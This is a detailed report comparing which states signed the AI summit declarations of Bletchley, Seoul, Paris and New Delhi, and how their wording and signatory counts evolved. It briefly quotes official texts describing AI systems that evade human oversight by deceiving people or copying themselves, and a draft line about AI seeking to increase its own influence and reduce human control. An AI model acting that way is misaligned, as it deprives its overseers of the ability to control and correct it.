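# Which states signed which AI summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

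## What an AI summit statement is and what signing one means

Governments issued a joint statement on behalf of a list of states at each of the four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) held between November 2023 and February 2026. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the United Kingdom as co-chair. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which ThePrint (2026), an Indian news site, dates to 16 to 20 February 2026. The statements are political and not legally binding. "Signatory" is a convenient word for a state or organisation on one of the official lists, although the hosts have used several different words.

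### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The first summit had a fairly narrow subject. Governments would consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", according to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government published the statement they agreed, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The frontier therefore moves as more capable models appear. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write a computer program and summarise a chemistry paper, whereas older systems did one job each. The definition also covers some narrow systems, built for a single kind of task, if their capabilities could cause harm. A program that designs new molecules is a plausible example.

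Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might deliberately misuse a powerful model, or its operators might lose control of it because it does not behave as they intended. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It does not define how much harm counts as catastrophic, and it gives no figure for deaths or damage.

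The ministers who met in Seoul were more specific about both misuse and loss of control. Their text, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes a model that helps a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

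### A political text, not a treaty

To join a major treaty, a state's representative usually signs it, and the state's own institutions, often including parliament, then ratify it. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound. The summit statements contain no ratification clause or date of entry into force. They also set up no body to check what signatories do afterwards, and they name no court or penalty. A government that signs one and then does nothing has broken no rule of international law, though it may be embarrassed if others point this out.

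Texts like these have become common enough that the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law, took them up as a topic in 2023. In 2026 it provisionally adopted a definition, which Santalova (2026) sets out in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. A non-legally binding international agreement is a written agreement between states, or involving international organisations, which "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. The drafting committee considers it "normally sufficient" for the text to say that it is not binding, as its chair explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). If the text does not say so, the committee expects lawyers to weigh the wording and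 circumstances together, case by case, and not to rely on the title alone.

The summit statements are non-binding, but this mostly has to be inferred from their wording and from how participants treated them. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain a clause declaring them non-binding. The New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), includes the words "voluntary and non-binding", but they describe the initiatives and guidelines it mentions, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources. The verbs are soft. Governments at Bletchley "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and in New Delhi they mostly "take note". The Bletchley text also expects national approaches to differ according to each country's circumstances and laws. At least one participant, the European Union (EU), recorded its view by processing all four statements as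 non-binding instruments. For Seoul, the label is on the first page of the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024).

A non-binding agreement can still have some legal effect, which is why the Commission's definition includes the words "as such". Fife noted that an agreement that creates no obligations can still serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined, and can have effects in domestic law. The summit statements seem very unlikely to have either effect, because they prescribe so little conduct. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi text.

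The word "signed" also has little specific meaning here, because governments use it interchangeably with "agreed", "endorsed" and "joined". The Bletchley list is headed "The countries represented were", which on its face records attendance, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) establishes that the countries attending "agreed to" the text. Australia's industry department, in a caption to the official photograph, wrote that they had "signed" it. The Seoul texts have no list at the end, and instead name the participants in their opening sentences. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) uses the phrase "agreed by world leaders represented", while Australia again wrote "signed". The Paris statement lists "signatories". The New Delhi list is headed "Endorsing countries/international organizations",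 but India's IT ministry used "endorsed", "joined" and "signatories" for the same act in a single announcement, which IANS quoted in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

None of these verbs changes the legal position, but "endorsing" indicates that a government made a decision, whereas "represented" indicates only that someone attended.

### From invitation to list

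The host first decides which countries to approach. For Bletchley, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened formal engagement in early September 2023, about two months before the summit. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the prime minister's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, then began talks with countries and AI companies. For Seoul, the hosts convened two groups. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme describes the larger group as countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI.

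Next the host circulates drafts, and each government clears the text at home. Most of this happens out of public view, except in the EU, where two institutions have to deal with each other in writing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, speaks for the Union at the summit, but it needs the approval of the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, even for texts with no legal force. In July 2016 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Council has a say over non-binding instruments agreed with outside countries, and the Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) introduced administrative steps for obtaining its approval.

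On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council that it meant to take part in the Paris summit and endorse the resulting statements. On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission showed drafts to the Council's working party on telecommunications on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the member states sent back written comments. The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Commission submitted a final version, revised in light of those comments, on 4 February. On 5 February the Council opened a written procedure, in which governments vote by correspondence instead of meeting, and later extended it twice. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the procedure closed at 19:09 on 6 February with all delegations in favour. Italy voted yes but added a reservation that it would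 decide later whether to join an AI platform announced in the statement, because too few details were available. Approving the statement therefore did not enrol a government in the projects it announced.

The summit opened four days later. By then the wording the EU would endorse was fixed, but the list of countries was still empty. The Council's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, begins "Participants from XX countries". A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI and describes this as in line with the earlier summits.

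New Delhi followed the same pattern on a tighter schedule. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the gathering date given in the Declaration, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It refers to "(number) countries" and ends with placeholder endorsers A, B and C. Two days later the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) put the text before the member states' ambassadors for their meeting of 18 February. The published Declaration matches the draft of 10 February almost word for word. It corrects grammar and spelling, and it drops the unfilled number, referring instead to participants "from countries and international organizations". Governments deciding in the last week were therefore choosing whether to be on the list and, judging by that draft, had little chance left to change the wording.

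When the EU endorses a summit statement, every member government has had a vote on it. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2023) for Bletchley records that all delegations voted in favour on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit began. Only six of the 27 member states appear on the Bletchley list under their own names. The other 21 approved the EU's endorsement but are not listed individually.

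Countries and organisations can also join a declaration after the summit ends, so any count of signatories needs a date. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The New Delhi declaration had been endorsed by 88 countries and organisations by 21 February 2026, and by 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

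### Why a state may be missing

When a state is missing from a summit statement's signatories, it is most often because it did not attend the summit. This explains every absence at Bletchley, where all 28 governments present signed, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported. The other 165 members of the United Nations were not on the original list of signatories. Of these, only New Zealand was among the governments whose attendance the UK confirmed on 31 October 2023, in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of attendees.

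New Zealand did not sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 because it was not represented, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). The country had a caretaker government at the time, and RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023) reported that two days earlier its business ministry was still discussing with London what level of representation would be proper. New Zealand agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement the following May and later joined the Bletchley Declaration, which its technology minister, Judith Collins, called "an important international agreement" in the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. Someone reading only the 2023 list might have mistaken New Zealand for a sceptic, though its absence had nothing to do with AI. Chile, by contrast, is on the list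 even though it was not among the confirmed governments.

A country can also be missing from a statement because it was not in the session that issued it. Seventeen countries listed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement do not appear in the leaders' text of the day before. That text was issued in the name of the leaders at a smaller session, so the seventeen countries' absence does not show that they objected to it.

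Some governments attend but have not decided whether to sign when the host publishes the list. Clearing a text takes time, and a delegation may still be waiting for instructions. On the last day of the Paris summit, the British prime minister's spokesperson said discussions were continuing, and the French presidency said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. In Seoul, the programme announced 30 countries for the ministers' session, but the statement names 27. The other three may not have attended, may have run out of time or may have disliked the wording, but neither document gives a reason.

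The remaining possibility is open refusal, as with the United States and the United Kingdom at Paris. A summit list names only the signatories, unlike a roll-call vote at the United Nations, which separates votes against from abstentions and absences. A refusal therefore becomes visible only when a government declares it, which can happen after the first headlines. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries and noted that the United States and the United Kingdom were not among them. At that point the US government had given no reason, and the British government was officially still in talks. Their absence from the list looked the same as that of a country that had never been asked to sign.

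## The four lists compared state by state

Ninety-eight states are on at least one of the four lists. Nineteen are on all four, counting New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late. Forty are on only one list, usually New Delhi's.

The Bletchley Declaration lists 28 states and the EU. New Zealand became the 29th state on 23 October 2024, but the UK government recorded this in a note under the list rather than adding it to the list. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 states and the EU in its opening sentence. The total usually given for Paris is 61 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, which is the African Union's secretariat. New Delhi's list has 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD).

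The Paris total of 61 is higher than the number of states the French government named at the summit. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which the French president's office issued on 11 February, lists 58 states. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 58 in English. The figure of 61 appeared in news reports the next day. The total alone does not identify the added states, and a net gain of three could also include a withdrawal or a correction. The Paris entries below, and all the overlaps calculated from them, therefore use the 58 names of 11 February.

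The table covers the 30 states on the Bletchley list or the Seoul ministers' list. The last column is for the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text from the smaller session, so a "no" there does not mean the state objected.

| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Seoul Declaration 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
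| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ireland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
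| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Yes (joined October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
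| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes (on the 11 February list) | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The other 68 states first appear at Paris or New Delhi:

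- **Paris and New Delhi (28):** Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Senegal, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden.
- **Paris only (6):** Djibouti, Monaco, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.
- **New Delhi only (34):** Albania, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Fiji, the Gambia, Guatemala, Guyana, Iceland, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Liechtenstein, the Maldives, Mauritius, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Paraguay, Peru, Russia, the Seychelles, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uzbekistan.

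Much of the increase at Paris came from listing every EU member. Six are listed individually at Bletchley and five on the Seoul ministers' list, but all 27 are on both the Paris and New Delhi lists. Of the 34 states that first appear at Paris, 21 are EU members, and the EU itself was already on both earlier lists. Without EU members, the lists have 22 states at Bletchley, 22 at Seoul, 31 at Paris and 63 at New Delhi, so most of the growth outside the EU came at New Delhi, a year after Paris.

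### How the Bletchley states sort

Of the 28 original Bletchley states, 18 are on all four lists. The other ten are each missing from at least one later list. Brazil, China and Ireland are not on the Seoul ministers' list. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States are not on the Paris list. Nigeria is not on the New Delhi list, and neither is Türkiye, which is therefore missing from two.

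Checking each struck-out state against the other lists then gives the full pattern:

- **On all four lists (18):** Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
- **Missing only from Paris (5):** Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
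- **Missing only from Seoul (3):** Brazil, China and Ireland.
- **Missing only from New Delhi (1):** Nigeria.
- **Missing from both Paris and New Delhi (1):** Türkiye.

Both the French and the Canadian copies of the Paris list include the UAE, so it probably belongs in the count. It is still the entry most worth checking against any later version of the list. Without it, 17 states would be on all four lists, six would be missing only from Paris, and the Paris list would have no Gulf states.

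Türkiye is the only one of the 28 states missing from more than one list, as it is absent from both Paris and New Delhi. Every other state that missed Seoul or Paris signed in New Delhi, including the two that openly refused the Paris text. Because 26 of the 28 states are on both the Bletchley and New Delhi lists, comparing only those two would show almost none of the changes in between.

Mexico and New Zealand joined the series at Seoul. Mexico is on every list from then on but has not joined the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined that declaration late, so it is on all four lists though it was not one of the original 28. The other 25 states on the Seoul ministers' list had all been at Bletchley.

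All ten states that signed the Seoul Declaration are among the 27 that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Eight of the ten are on all four lists: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The other two, the United Kingdom and the United States, are on every list except the Paris one.

Of the 58 Paris signatories, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The other seven are Nigeria and six states that signed only the Paris statement. Of the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, 39 are not on the Paris list. Five of those 39 had signed at Bletchley, and the other 34 had never signed a summit statement before.

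### Why the published counts differ

Reports of the Paris summit give at least five signatory totals: 58, 60, 61, 63 and 64. The totals differ mostly because of whether the reporter counted organisations and when they checked the list.

The Brussels Times counted 58 countries on the day of the summit, which matches the Élysée's list. Adding the EU and the African Union Commission gives the 60 signatories "so far" in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. By 12 February the number of countries had reached 61, a figure AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes to an Élysée statement. Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), a report from the UAE's state news agency, has the same number. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international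 organisations* has the clearest breakdown, listing 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission for a total of 63 signatories.

Other sources count both states and organisations in the 61. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, refers to 61 "countries and regional blocs". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, includes the African Union among 61 "nations". If they were right, only 59 states would have signed. Climate Action's version is more likely to be right, because it counts states and organisations separately and its figures add up.

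The figure of 64 is harder to explain. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an article on the human-resources news site HCAMag, gives 60 signatories in its opening sentence and 64 further down, where it mentions the Vatican. The Vatican alone cannot explain the difference, since it was already one of the 58 states on 11 February. HCAMag may have used a different version of the list or miscounted.

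The Élysée's English release, also dated 11 February, has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so they cover only 57 different states. The other 15 are organisations, among them the United Nations, the Paris university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. One entry reads "European Commission (and the 27 member states)", although all 27 also have their own entries. The French release lists Estonia once, includes Cambodia and keeps only two of the organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. It therefore looks like a corrected version, and it also has 58 state entries.

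The footnotes to the Paris text can also cause errors, because some of the countries they name are not listed as signatories. In the Élysée's releases, one footnote names the nine founding members of a public-interest AI platform. All nine signed the statement, so confusing the two groups would do little harm. The text also cites a separate agreement, the Paris Pact for People and the Planet. A footnote lists that pact's members, including the United Kingdom, but being listed there does not mean a country signed the AI statement.

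New Delhi's totals are easier to reconcile because they differ mostly as a result of the list still growing. Observers had expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The total that day was 88, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Headlines about "88 countries" therefore overcounted the countries by two.

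The three late joiners, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bring the total to the 91 that IANS reported. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the same set without IFAD. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries, one more than the announced joiners account for.

An earlier copy of the list, posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), narrows down the extra state. It already includes Bangladesh but not Guatemala. Its numbering runs three behind the ministry's from Guyana onwards, which suggests that it has 89 entries, the original 88 plus Bangladesh. It also lacks two states that fall alphabetically between Canada and Fiji. One must be Costa Rica, which joined after the first 88. The Week's report of 21 February already named China, Denmark, Estonia and Ethiopia as endorsers,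 so the other is Chile, Colombia, Croatia, Cuba, Cyprus, Czechia or Egypt. The ministry's list puts Colombia after Croatia, out of alphabetical order, which might mean that Colombia was added late or just sorted wrongly.

Counts for the earlier summits are also ambiguous, but the differences are smaller. A total of 29 for Bletchley can mean the 28 original states and the EU, which is how CSIS counts, or 29 states including New Zealand. For Seoul, CSIS counts the 11 signatories of the leaders' text, including the EU, and lists that figure beside 61 for Paris. The ministers' text, which had 28 signatories, is the better comparison and shows much smaller growth from Seoul to Paris.

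Attendance figures are a poor guide to how many governments declined to sign. The Week reported that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit. If all 90 endorsing states were among them, about 28 took part without endorsing the declaration. The Paris text refers to participants from more than 100 countries, but these included companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments. Many of the 40 or so countries that had participants in Paris but are not on the list may have had no government delegation there.

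## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023: China and the United States on one text

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the four summit statements that both warns of catastrophic harm and includes China and the United States among its signatories. The wording made agreement easier, because most of the text records what governments believe about AI and fairly little of it concerns what they will do.

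### The clauses on frontier risk

The declaration begins with the benefits of AI, then covers existing risks such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. Frontier AI comes up only in the fourth paragraph. Governments did not agree on which risks should come first. The UK government's summary of the discussions records "a range of views", and some participants thought that harms to democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent. The declaration calls all the existing risks "critically important" and does not rank them.

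The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI relative to the best models of the day, without setting a threshold for computing power or listing any models. The governments named two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that a system does what its builders intended. According to the declaration, these dangers exist partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

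The declaration names two domains of special concern, cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentions disinformation beside them only as a risk that frontier systems might amplify. It then asserts a potential for catastrophic harm without giving a probability or date, so a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely could agree to it as readily as one that thinks it close.

The sentence is also milder than the British prime minister's language, and the declaration mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Six days earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) had quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had also raised the "most unlikely but extreme" possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system.

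*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes an earlier, blunter draft of the declaration, dated 16 October, that had gone to attendees.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text of 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
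| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Systems for which developers have a special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The largest change is in the row on loss of control. The draft described AI systems that might pursue power for themselves, whereas the final text describes systems that do not behave as people intended. It is unclear which governments asked for the changes. The final text kept the word "catastrophic". British officials seem to have been comfortable with the draft's vocabulary, because the UK government's press release for the declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still uses "potentially dangerous".

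### What governments undertook to do

Among the declaration's soft verbs, the closest to a promise is "resolve", which appears four times. The governments resolved to:

- work together towards AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible;
- "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, in order to identify them, understand them and "as appropriate act";
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
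- keep up a global dialogue on AI and continue safety research.

The declaration does not commit any government to pass a law, test a model, share information about a model or spend a particular sum. The only date it sets is 2024, for the next meeting.

The declaration also has a two-part agenda for frontier risk. The first part is to identify risks "of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. These policies should include more transparency from private developers, ways to measure and test what models can do, and more expertise inside government.

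The declaration's firmest language about conduct concerns companies, so a government could agree with it and leave the work to them. The governments affirmed that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems, including through testing. They also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

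In a more specific commitment outside the declaration, all the countries at the summit agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the end of the summit, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that every country had committed to nominate experts, a promise that outsiders can check, unlike the four resolutions.

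### Wording that suited different governments

The governments at Bletchley had different plans for AI. The EU was negotiating the AI Act, a detailed law that sorts AI systems by level of risk. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted the summit's approach to align with that law. The United Kingdom was not planning such a law, and Sunak had said on 26 October that its answer was "not to rush to regulate". China already had detailed rules. Many of the developing countries on the list were more worried about missing the benefits of AI.

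Two clauses accommodate these differences by referring to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". One allows governments to make "classifications and categorisations of risk" where appropriate. This suits both the EU's law and China's own proposals, which called for "tiered and category-based management" of AI, without requiring either side to accept the other's categories.

The phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" appears in all four sentences containing "resolve". It names no forum, which was useful because governments favoured different ones and each could take it to mean those in which it had a seat. The British press release mentions the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on AI. Of these, China belongs only to the United Nations, where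 it wanted a new AI institution.

Under the declaration, countries should also consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. This is close to British policy and probably suited Washington too, although the United States was already going further than the declaration. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) notes that, days before the summit, the White House issued an executive order requiring some developers to disclose training runs and test results to the government.

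For developing countries, the declaration mentions capacity building, meaning help for poorer states to build and use AI themselves, as well as the digital divide and the "development gap". The wording is weak here too, since governments only "welcome" policies that "could help". At the summit, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa.

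### The dispute over inviting China

Sunak justified inviting China in his speech of 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Britain also wanted China there because several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, and China's presence would give the summit more weight and help Britain's claim to a leading role in AI governance.

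The invitation fit poorly with Britain's other policies on China. The government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and had decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G network. Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, tried to reconcile the two positions by narrowing the agenda. He said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the summit was about safety and "absolutely not" about technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies.

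Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him saying she was "deeply disturbed" and asking him to withdraw the invitation to China. She argued that China uses AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a harder line on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, but did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

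The declaration contains almost nothing to comply with, which weakens Truss's point about compliance. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, were divided but raised a more practical objection. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* warned that China's presence might make other states less keen to attend, increase discord and inhibit discussion of some topics. The researchers thought smaller side meetings would partly solve this, and the British hosts did roughly that on the second day.

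Chatham House mentioned dissenting voices among Britain's allies without naming any, and noted an expectation that Britain would stay closer to the US line. The US Commerce Department had just hardened that line on 17 October by announcing tighter restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House thought that China was keeping open the option of withdrawing late, and on 26 October Sunak admitted that he could not be completely certain China would come.

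### China's position in its own words

On 18 October, the day after the chip announcement, President Xi Jinping presented China's own proposals at a forum in Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published them as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General five days later. China had therefore set out a complete position before the Bletchley summit.

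Like the Bletchley Declaration, the initiative addresses both misuse and loss of control. It calls on countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also proposes a testing system based on levels of risk. But it has no separate category for frontier AI and does not mention catastrophic harm, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its strongest warning is of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges".

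Much of the initiative concerns access to AI. It calls for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Chatham House read the second phrase as a reference to the American controls. The summary of core points in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) includes the line about exclusive groups and the proposal for a UN institution, but omits the line about terrorists.

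Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, represented the country at Bletchley and spoke at the opening session on 1 November. His speech followed the initiative closely. He said that all countries, large or small, have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to an official translation that Reuters quoted. He also called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms, in a sentence taken almost unchanged from the initiative. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, quoted him on a "people-centred approach", which is the initiative's first proposal.

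The official Chinese account was conciliatory. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation considered AI governance to bear on the fate of all humanity, asked for more representation of developing countries and offered to help build an international mechanism open to everyone. The report mentions neither the attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures nor the Bletchley Declaration, which China agreed to the same day.

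### The testing statement of 2 November

On the second day, Sunak chaired a meeting of a smaller group, which agreed a separate text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, but not China. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The same ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration six months later.

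The testing statement goes further than the Bletchley Declaration by giving governments a responsibility. They recognised a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test the frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. Governments also planned to build their own testing capacity and, if they could do so securely, to share results with countries where a model would be in use. These were plans, to be carried out "depending on their circumstances", but Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and wanted it ready to assess the models due for release the following year.

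China agreed on 1 November that developers have a responsibility to test their systems, but it is not among the governments that agreed on 2 November to see that someone other than the developers tests them. Some accounts wrongly include China in the second agreement. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that Britain had persuaded China to sign the commitment on testing before release.

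It is unclear whether China refused the second text or never had the chance to join. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said on the first day that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. After the summit, China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although he was not in the official photograph. The ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal and referred questions about the arrangements to the British, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The British government also declined to discuss individual countries.

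China was also one of 18 Bletchley states missing from the testing statement. So were Brazil, India, Israel and Switzerland, so China's absence alone does not prove that it was deliberately excluded. Dowden's remark is better evidence, as is the statement's expectation that governments will work with others that have "aligned interests". The United States would probably not have shared security tests of its best models with a country to which it had just restricted chip sales. Chinese commentators had expected this. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance*, Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, accused "like-minded" countries of forming a "small circle" after reports that Britain might bar Chinese officials from half the summit.

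### What China's signature was worth

The best argument that China's signature mattered is that its own account of AI risk, published two weeks earlier, had mentioned neither frontier AI nor catastrophic harm. At Bletchley it accepted references to both in a text that Britain had drafted, even though new American chip restrictions had just given it a good excuse not to attend. A government that regarded catastrophic risk as a Western pretext for holding back competitors could have stayed away or insisted on removing the word "catastrophic".

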